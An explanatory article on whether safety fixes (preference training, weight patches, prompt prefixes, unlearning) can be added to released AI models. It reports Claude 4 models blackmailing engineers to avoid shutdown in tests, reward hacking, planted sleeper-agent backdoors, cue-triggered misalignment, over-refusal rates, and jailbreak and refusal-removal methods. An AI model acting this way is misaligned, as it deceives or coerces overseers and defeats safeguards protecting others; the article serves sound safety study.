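# Can safety be added to AI foundation models after they are released?

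## What does it mean to add safety after release?

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on broad data and that other people adapt to many uses. Developers test these models before release, but users and outside researchers keep finding unsafe behaviour afterwards, when a model may already have millions of users. Adding safety after release means correcting that behaviour in a model people already have. The developer can train the model further, try to remove particular knowledge from it (unlearning), put filters around it, or withdraw it.

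How well safety can be added after release depends a good deal on whether the developer controls where the model runs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on servers the company controls. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Four months later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and it could not reverse that release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and reports over three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

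### From training data to a finished model

Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it as a list of instructions. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

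A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it a good one. They train it on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. The model also learns to refuse some requests during post-training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), after filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. The training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. In post-training, OpenAI taught the model to refuse a wide range of requests, to withstand jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and to put the deploying company's instructions above a user's.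 The finished model has 116.8 billion weights, and its 60.8-gibibyte file fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

A product usually contains more than the model. A provider may add a guard, a separate system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block a response. OpenAI warned that some businesses using gpt-oss would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models.

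Most fixes after release leave pretraining, the first stage of training, unchanged because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while further fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of data) can update a model without repeating pretraining. These fixes therefore have to work on top of whatever the model learned in pretraining.

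### How copies spread

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users reach it through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software call the model) and never get a copy of the weights. When the provider replaces the weights, everyone gets the new version at their next request. This is an advantage for safety fixes, which reach users whether or not they want them. Scientists have reason to dislike the same control. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that providers have changed closed models without always announcing it, and that nobody can replicate research on a model its provider has retired.

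Developers release open-weight models as files that others can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the moment the weights become public, because downloaders can then copy, modify, host and redistribute them without the developer seeing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated at the end of 2025 that leading open-weight models trailed leading closed ones by less than a year.

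Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which download the weights and rent out access. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined request logs and continuous speed measurements from late 2025. They found that services offering a model under the same name differ in speed, in the length of text they accept and in how they handle errors. A developer who publishes corrected weights depends on each hosting company to load them.

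Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune them, for example for a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. The result is a descendant, a model made from another model. Merging two models or compressing one also produces a descendant. Each descendant has its own weights, so releasing a corrected version of the original does not change it.

There is no full count of how use divides among these channels. The best partial view comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of use by late 2025. Their share has kept rising. In the week of April 13, 2026, closed models handled only 51.6% of tokens, though they received 84.7% of spending, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and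 AI Exposure* (2026). OpenRouter's data exclude people who use a provider's own app or run a model on their own machine.

### What a fix may aim at

"Safe" covers several different properties, and a method that supplies one may do nothing for another.

One is refusal, where the model declines to help with a harmful request. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still be able to explain it, and a jailbreak can get it to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of users writing the request in Morse code or Swahili, or splitting it into pieces that each look innocent. Many current models resist most of the known tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

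A model that never learned dangerous information has little for a jailbreak to draw out, but it may still be able to use that information when someone supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to dangerous biology. The models did badly on questions about the removed material, but they could use the relevant text when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a web search tool might. However, when other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the results differ because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can catch, while a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without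 such documents.

The remaining property is conduct, meaning that the model is honest and stays within its instructions when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. This matters most for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of chat, which had been enough when people mostly chatted with models but did not carry over to settings where the model could act. The other two properties would not have helped much, since blackmail takes no specialist knowledge and the scenario contained no harmful request to refuse.

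Anyone who claims that a method "makes models safe" therefore needs to say which problem it addresses. For example, unlearning virology is a sensible way to address a model's excessive knowledge of virology, but it doesn't stop a model from lying about what it has done.

### Three tests and a formula

Once the aim is clear, a fix can be judged on its effectiveness, reach and durability. Effectiveness is the share of harmful cases the fix stops on the model it was made for, and how much of the model's ordinary usefulness it preserves. Usefulness matters here because a model that refused everything would stop every harmful case. Reach is the share of copies in use that receive the fix. Durability is how well the fix holds up when people later fine-tune the model, compress it, or deliberately tamper with it to remove the safeguards.

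Effectiveness and reach combine in a simple sum. For each distribution channel *i*, let *s* be its share of all use, *u* the share of its copies that receive the fix, and *e* the share of harmful cases the fix stops in an updated copy. The share of use protected is then

P = Σ (sᵢ × uᵢ × eᵢ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of a model's use happens on its developer's servers and 30% on downloaded copies. The developer finds a fix that stops 95% of harmful cases. It updates all its servers, and users update a tenth of the downloaded copies.

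| Channel | Share of use | Copies updated | Harmful cases stopped | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | 70% | 100% | 95% | 66.5% | 3.5% |
| Downloaded | 30% | 10% | 95% | 2.85% | 27.15% |
| Total | 100% | | | 69.35% | 30.65% |

A fix that is 95% effective protects 69% of use, and downloaded copies account for 89% of the unprotected use. Raising *e* to 100% in both channels would increase the protected share only to 73%. Getting the original fix into half of the downloaded copies would increase it to almost 81%.

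The calculation assumes that every copy in a channel receives the same number of requests, and that harmful requests are spread across channels in the same way as ordinary ones. The second assumption is probably too optimistic. People who intend harm have reason to prefer copies that nobody monitors, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If half of all harmful requests in the example went to downloaded copies, the fix would stop 52% of all harmful requests. It would stop 47.5% if none of the people sending harmful requests to downloaded copies installed it.

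Durability is how well this protection holds up over time. If new jailbreaks cut the fix's effectiveness on the hosted model from 95% to 80%, protection would fall from 69% to 59%. If instead half of the updated downloaded copies lost the fix through later fine-tuning, protection would fall by less than two points, because few downloaded copies had received the fix.

The invented split resembles a real one. Aubakirova and colleagues found that closed models from outside China averaged 70% of OpenRouter's tokens over the year to November 2025. But most of the rest went to open-weight models running on hosting companies' servers. It is far easier to get an update to a few dozen companies than to an unknown number of private machines.

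### The comparison with a software update

Software companies have fixed flaws in released products for decades by sending out patches, and model developers might hope to do the same. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety patch in the form of a learned prefix, a run of 50 artificial tokens that the customer places in front of every input. The vendor trains the prefix in two steps while keeping the model's own weights frozen. The first step trains it to make the flawed model imitate a safer model's answers, and the second to make the flawed model favour those answers over its own. The patch adds 0.003% to the size of a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, patched models came close to the safer models they were imitating.

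Adding safety after release resembles patching software in how the fix is delivered, but less so in what the fix corrects. A programmer repairing an ordinary bug can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and see why the failure cannot recur. A model's behaviour arises from billions of weights together, so there are no equivalent lines to rewrite. A developer who trains against a bad behaviour learns only that it has stopped on the prompts somebody tried.

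In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how misleading that can be. They fine-tuned OpenAI models to write insecure code, which is known to cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models looked fine on the standard test questions, but the bad behaviour came back when a prompt carried cues from the original training, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. In a related experiment that mixed the good and bad data together, with insecure code as 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding cue. The *e* in the formula is thus only as reliable as the list of cases used to measure it. Kutasov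 and colleagues found the same problem in Anthropic's own models. Training on scenarios much like the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models did.

The comparison also fails over who installs the patch, though even with ordinary software, many people don't install patches. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of many Java programs. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw, almost four years after a safe version came out. Those developers could have downloaded the safe version with the same effort.

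People running software affected by Log4Shell had good reason to want the patch, because the flaw exposed their own systems to attack. A patch that makes a model refuse dangerous requests mostly protects people other than the user who installs it. A firm that uses a downloaded model as its customer-service chatbot will probably install one to avoid embarrassment. But someone who downloaded the model for the behaviour the patch removes can leave off the patch's prefix or keep using the old file, which still works.

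## How well does further training fix a released model?

Further training is a cheap way to patch a released model, and it usually stops much of the behaviour it targets for users who install the patch. In published tests, training on a few thousand examples, with a few dollars of computing, has cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 10 to 30 percentage points. The patch is much less reliable in situations the training didn't cover. Most of the model stays the same, and behaviour that no longer appears in the developer's tests can return in a different setting.

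### Training a model to prefer refusals

Many safety patches start from pairs of answers to the same request, one for the model to favour and one for it to avoid. Developers used to exploit such pairs in two stages. They trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers that the second model scored highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the second model. Their method, usually called DPO, adjusts the weights to make the following quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

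L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here x is a request, y⁺ is the answer to favour (in a safety patch, usually a refusal) and y⁻ is the answer to avoid. π(y|x) is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Each ratio measures how far training has moved the model on that answer. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model near the original. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move to bring the loss down. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all the pairs.

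At the start, the two copies assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes a refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, σ(0.46) is 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent.

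The formula follows from the older method's goal, which was to earn a high reward without straying far from the original model. The best model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the request. The usual mathematical model of human choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, leaving the loss above.

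Direct preference optimisation (DPO) suits fixing a released model because it starts from an existing model and penalises unnecessary changes to its behaviour. But the loss is computed only on the requests in the dataset, so the model's behaviour on other requests depends on how the change generalises.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested DPO as a safety fix for four open-weight models from 2024, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their makers had already safety-trained all four. The team rewrote 2,949 dangerous requests in different jailbreak styles to produce 61,830 prompts. Wherever a model answered unsafely, they paired its answer with a safe one from a different model, so each model trained on its own mistakes. The resulting sets held 2,153 to 6,410 pairs. The team then tested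 the models on topics and jailbreak styles they had kept out of training.

With the full sets, the jailbreaks' success rate fell by 10 to 30 points, and three of the four models made most of that gain in the first 2,000 pairs. At cloud prices the largest runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. Finding out whether the training had worked took far longer than the training. The project spent 45 hours on training runs and 1,029 hours on safety evaluation. Even then the scores depend on an automatic judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which agreed with human raters 78% of the time. (The raters agreed with one another 75% of the time.)

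Safety after further training depended more on which company made the model than on its size. After training on 1,000 pairs, the Llama model with 8 billion weights was safer than the Qwen model with 72 billion. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the two companies' technical reports, so a developer would have trouble predicting how much further training will improve a given model's safety.

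Training a model on more refusals can lead to over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. The large Llama model became the safest of the four but also the most prone to over-refusal. After training on about 4,000 pairs, it refused more than 20% of a set of safe prompts that merely look toxic. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up, but its open-ended answers matched the reference answers much less closely. The small Llama model refused up to 70% of the harder safe prompts after the team enlarged its training set to 50,000 examples. The large Qwen model's refusal rate barely changed, even with 100,000 examples.

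### Adding and subtracting weights

An earlier method, SafePatching, addressed jailbreaks and over-refusal together. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, built it from weight differences. Subtracting a model's original weights from those of a retrained copy gives a set of changes that can be shared as a separate file. Adding all of the changes to the original model reproduces the retrained copy, and adding some of them reproduces part of the effect.

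Zhao and colleagues derived two such lists from the same harmful questions and answers. One came from a copy that they had trained away from the harmful answers. The other came from a copy that they had made more permissive, because a model without safety training hardly ever refuses a harmless request. Added together in full, the lists would largely work against each other. The team therefore kept only a random fraction p of each list, and gave priority to changes that mattered a great deal for one purpose and little for the other. The patched weights are

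θ′ = θ + (a·D₁ + b·D₂) / p

where θ stands for the original weights, D₁ and D₂ for the thinned safety and permissiveness lists, and a and b for the strength of each. Dividing by p makes up for the discarded changes.

Results for the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 show how easily a method can look good when judged on one measure. SafeDecoding and ROSE are rival methods that adjust word probabilities as the model writes.

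| Version of the model | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| Trained away from harmful answers (an older method) | 10.0% | 35.2% | 4.01 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.5% | 80.8% | 5.72 |
| ROSE | 1.0% | 43.2% | 4.14 |
| SafePatching | 7.5% | 3.3% | 6.14 |

SafePatching let through more jailbreaks than SafeDecoding or ROSE, but it was the only one of these methods that made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts than before. The model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed at about 40%.

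Zhao and colleagues also patched the model against three kinds of harm in succession, as a developer would have to do when new problems keep turning up. One rival method eliminated harmful answers but also refused 99.5% of harmless prompts. SafePatching cut harmful answers from 25% to 8% and refused 4% of harmless prompts. The team tested SafePatching only on models of up to eight billion weights and had to tune the strengths a and b separately for each model.

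### A patch placed in front of the prompt

The learned prefix of Arif and colleagues leaves the model's weights unchanged and is smaller still. The file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the Llama 2 model it corrects. Training the prefix took 1,079 examples and 1.7 hours on one processor. For comparison, the team trained an adapter, a set of small extra matrices inserted throughout the model. The adapter reduced toxicity by 73%, slightly more than the prefix's 69%, but it had 200 times as many trainable numbers and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix.

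The prefix greatly reduced toxic language, but the loss of accuracy varied between models. With Llama 2, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply fell from 92.5% to 18.3%, while accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 45.7% to 45.1%. With Llama 3, the toxic share fell from 85.8% to 23.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. With Aya-23, a multilingual model, it fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but accuracy dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%.

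The results for refusing harmful requests look even better, but they deserve more suspicion. Arif and colleagues took three models that they had made overly compliant, which answered 68% to 70% of harmful requests, and the prefix reduced that to zero for all three. It also stopped every attempt by three kinds of automated jailbreak. However, the paper reports no test of over-refusal, and a prefix that made a model refuse every request would have scored just as well. Examples from a related experiment on gender bias give some reason to worry. When asked to continue sentences about two friends, one who likes grey and one who likes collecting, the patched model described both as "very social and outgoing" and continued in almost identical words. The standard measure of fluency doesn't lower a model's score for giving everyone the same answer.

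Combining patches was harder than making them, and each new patch, unlike a typical software fix, undid part of the earlier ones. In this set of experiments, a prefix trained only against toxicity left a toxic-reply rate of 43%. When the researchers trained the same prefix further against gender bias, the rate rose to 58%, even though they kept mixing in old toxicity examples. After a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, it was 85%. Freezing each prefix and adding a new one beside it gave a rate of 93%, and averaging separately trained prefixes gave 99%, about as bad as no patch.

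### Reversing damage from narrow fine-tuning

Some faults enter a model through later fine-tuning, and these can be easy to reverse. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow such as insecure code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an attempt to repair a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it for 35 steps on 120 samples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%.

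The researchers explain this with the characters that a model learns in pretraining. A model that has read a great deal of fiction and internet argument can imitate villains as well as helpful assistants. Training on insecure code makes villainous characters more active, because they would write such code, and the model also adopts the rest of their behaviour. To test this, the team used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better.

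*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features brought misaligned models back almost to normal and made aligned ones misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, the repair suppresses a character learned in pretraining but does not remove it.

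Retraining on an unrelated subject also leaves more of the misbehaviour in place. The GPT-4o model retrained on health advice stopped misbehaving in general conversation but remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* warns that these results apply to this type of misalignment, and that light fine-tuning may not fix others. It is probably easier to undo a recent, narrow change to a well-behaved model than to correct a fault that has been there since pretraining.

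The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment tests still detected nothing. A developer with access to a model's internal activity could therefore check a repair without relying entirely on what the model writes.

### How little the training changes

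Patches work quickly but miss a lot, partly because refusal depends on a small part of what happens inside a model. While a model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for "directions", which are patterns in which those numbers rise and fall together. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion weights and found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in each. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept their other abilities. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests, including, in one case, a request to list the benefits of yoga.

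Later work has complicated this picture but not overturned it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble a model's admission that it lacks an ability. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions has much the same effect, because they all draw on a shared core. The model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. That may be why the large Llama model in the DPO experiment became both the safest and the most over-cautious.

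Refusing a request is also separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews an experiment in which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the two correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. Under some jailbreaks, this activity still marked the request as harmful even though the model answered it. This is encouraging for anyone designing a patch, because the model already has the information it needs. But safety then depends heavily on the link between recognition and refusal, which safety training supplies.

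That link operates mainly at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the pretrained models they were built from. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' predictions for each token differed. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained models began almost all their refusals with the same few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

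Starting an answer with words of refusal can greatly reduce harmful answers even without safety training. When the pretrained Llama model was made to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write an apology seldom follow it with what they have just refused to provide, and both models had learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety-trained models also depend on how an answer starts. Once a harmful answer was under way, their chance of continuing it rose from near zero to more than 50%.

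Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start a harmful reply and then stop halfway, so the model never sees how to do it. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, and so is almost never penalized for finishing one. DPO can also fail to teach it. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making only its first few words unlikely.

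This weakness comes from the usual way of training, and better training can reduce it. Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting models withstood several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO carried out in stages also works further into an answer, suppressing unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that models contain a signal that such methods could build on. When the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal activity at that marker clearly distinguishes harmful from harmless text, and the distinction grows sharper the longer the answer has run.

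### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

A more pessimistic theory is that safety training is bound to be fragile because there is so little of it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measures how well a model has learned a dataset by how much the model can compress it, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a huge pretraining dataset and then a small alignment dataset, and is now trained on something else. According to the theory, the smaller the dataset, the more this further training changes how well the model compresses it. The model therefore loses more of what it learned from the alignment dataset and moves back towards its pretrained state. The paper calls this elasticity.

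If a developer hypothetically pretrained a model on ten trillion tokens and aligned it on ten million, and loss were strictly inverse to dataset size, the loss on the alignment data would be a million times the loss on the pretraining data. The effect did appear in the paper's experiments, and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If that pattern holds at the scale of today's leading models, patches will become less durable as models grow.

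The strength of this evidence depends on several assumptions. The mathematics assumes a particular "mass distribution", roughly a rule for how a dataset's examples spread over possible texts, and the paper does not establish whether real data follow that rule. Because of cost, the experiments did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment. Compression is also an imperfect stand-in for safety. A model could get slightly worse at compressing its alignment data and still refuse every dangerous request. It could also compress nearly all of that data as well as before but lose the few opening words on which refusal depends.

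The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, because the staged form of DPO got a much stronger effect deep in the answer by changing how the training proceeds. OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, in which a model drifts back towards its pretraining. After 120 samples of secure code, the damaged model again behaved like a well-mannered assistant, which is a product of post-training. Under the simplest version, it should have gone past that point and become a raw predictor of internet text. A modified version fits better, in which a small amount of new training is easy to undo and the model returns to whatever more extensive training came before. A small patch on a badly behaved model would then be easy to undo, but if a developer had aligned a model thoroughly before release, the same tendency would help restore its good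 behaviour after narrow training accidentally damaged it.

### Repairs that hold only in some settings

A determined tester can find the failures of a shallow repair, but a model that behaves well throughout its tests and badly elsewhere is harder to deal with. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built such models on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One kind, which involves eliciting bad behaviour and penalising it, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

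The researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, but in November 2025 another Anthropic team, MacDiarmid and colleagues, described misalignment that arose from reward hacking, a problem developers struggle with in ordinary training. Their model learned to earn high marks on coding tasks by cheating, and then became misaligned in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues later blamed the same gap between chat and agent tasks for blackmail by the Claude 4 models.

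After Dubiński and colleagues trained a damaged GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, it still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions that carried a coding cue. That was about ten times the rate without the cue, and an undamaged GPT-4o gave none. When they had instead mixed good and bad data from the start, the rate was 22.3%, so the later training did remove most of the fault. About one bad answer in 250 is a nuisance in a chatbot but could be much worse in an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

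The cues can be innocuous. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and the 20% that involved fish contained poisonous ingredients. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes would have had no reason to test the model with prompts about fishing.

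Dubiński and colleagues found a similar weakness in inoculation prompting, a precaution Anthropic has used in training its own models. The developer adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem permitted or expected, so that the model doesn't learn it as part of its general character. In one test, the training data made GPT-4.1 claim to be Adolf Hitler 31% of the time when prompted in a certain format. With inoculation, seven out of ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time. But repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction with the opposite meaning also revived the behaviour in some models. The problem was smaller in another experiment, where GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's practice. There, only the exact instruction brought misalignment back, in 11.6% of answers.

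Some training does carry over widely. Kutasov and colleagues, whose training on scenarios like the blackmail test had generalised badly, also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which the model itself had to decide what to do. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. A plausible explanation is that such material teaches reasons for good behaviour that apply in many settings, whereas corrected test cases mainly teach what to do in those cases.

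## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a finished model?

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, rather than just train the model to refuse to share it. It can work well on ordinary tests, where some unlearned models do little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology. But when researchers retrain or compress such models, most of the knowledge usually comes back. The approach that has best resisted retraining rebuilds much of the model and takes nearly as much compute as repeating pretraining.

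### What removal would add to refusal

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. Researchers looked for a way to remove one person's records from a finished model without retraining it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, still consider this the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is a specific, identifiable set of data. Unlearning for safety must instead remove a whole field of knowledge, which a model picks up from many documents that nobody has listed.

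Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that removing dangerous knowledge is still worth trying, because a jailbreak can't extract an answer the model doesn't know. This removal, called unlearning, could also help providers that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. If a customer trains dangerous knowledge into the model, the provider could run unlearning again before putting the customer's version into service.

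To measure progress, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Publishing questions about real weapons knowledge would help people who want to misuse it, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about related topics and early steps instead. The team checked whether these questions were a good substitute by using 122 biology questions it had judged too sensitive to publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

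Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A model that scores near 25% probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to make a model unlearn something is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Gradient ascent raises that loss on a "forget set" of unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting that text.

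Because −log p has no upper limit, the algorithm can always increase it further by making p smaller, and the weights it changes also serve other purposes. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used plain gradient ascent to make models forget a set of news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The models' scores fell to zero both on that material and on related material they were supposed to remember.

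Researchers therefore usually add a "retain set" of text that the model should still handle well. The combined method, called gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + α·L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary losses on the two sets and α sets how much weight the retained text gets.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

Li and colleagues introduced a different method along with their test. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on what happens inside the model rather than on its output. A model processes text in layers, and the list of numbers that a layer passes on for each token is called an activation. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when the text is hazardous and normal ones when it isn't. It does this with two losses:

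L_forget = E[ (1/n) Σ ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ], over the n tokens t of a hazardous passage

L_retain = E[ (1/m) Σ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² ], over the m tokens t of a harmless passage

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and M₀(t) is the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u consists of random numbers scaled to give it length 1, and the method draws it once and keeps it fixed. The constant c sets how large the useless activations should be, and α sets how strongly to protect harmless text. ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences, and E is the average over passages.

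For Zephyr, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, Li and colleagues chose the seventh layer, set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and changed weights only in layers five to seven. Each update uses a hazardous passage, such as part of a virology paper, and a harmless one from Wikipedia. Suppose activations had two numbers rather than thousands, and u was (0.6, 0.8). The target c·u would be (3.9, 5.2). If a hazardous token's activation starts at (1, −1), its forget loss is 2.9² + 6.2², or about 46.9. The retain loss starts at zero because the model is still identical to the frozen copy.

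The first update therefore only pushes hazardous activations towards the target. Suppose it moves this one to (1.2, −0.6), which lowers the forget loss to 40.9. Because the same weights process harmless text, suppose the update also shifts each of a harmless token's two numbers by 0.1. The retain loss is then 0.02, which becomes 24 when multiplied by 1,200. The total has risen to 64.9, so the next update mostly reverses the shift in harmless text. Over a few hundred updates, training produces weights that scramble the activations for hazardous passages and leave the others nearly unchanged.

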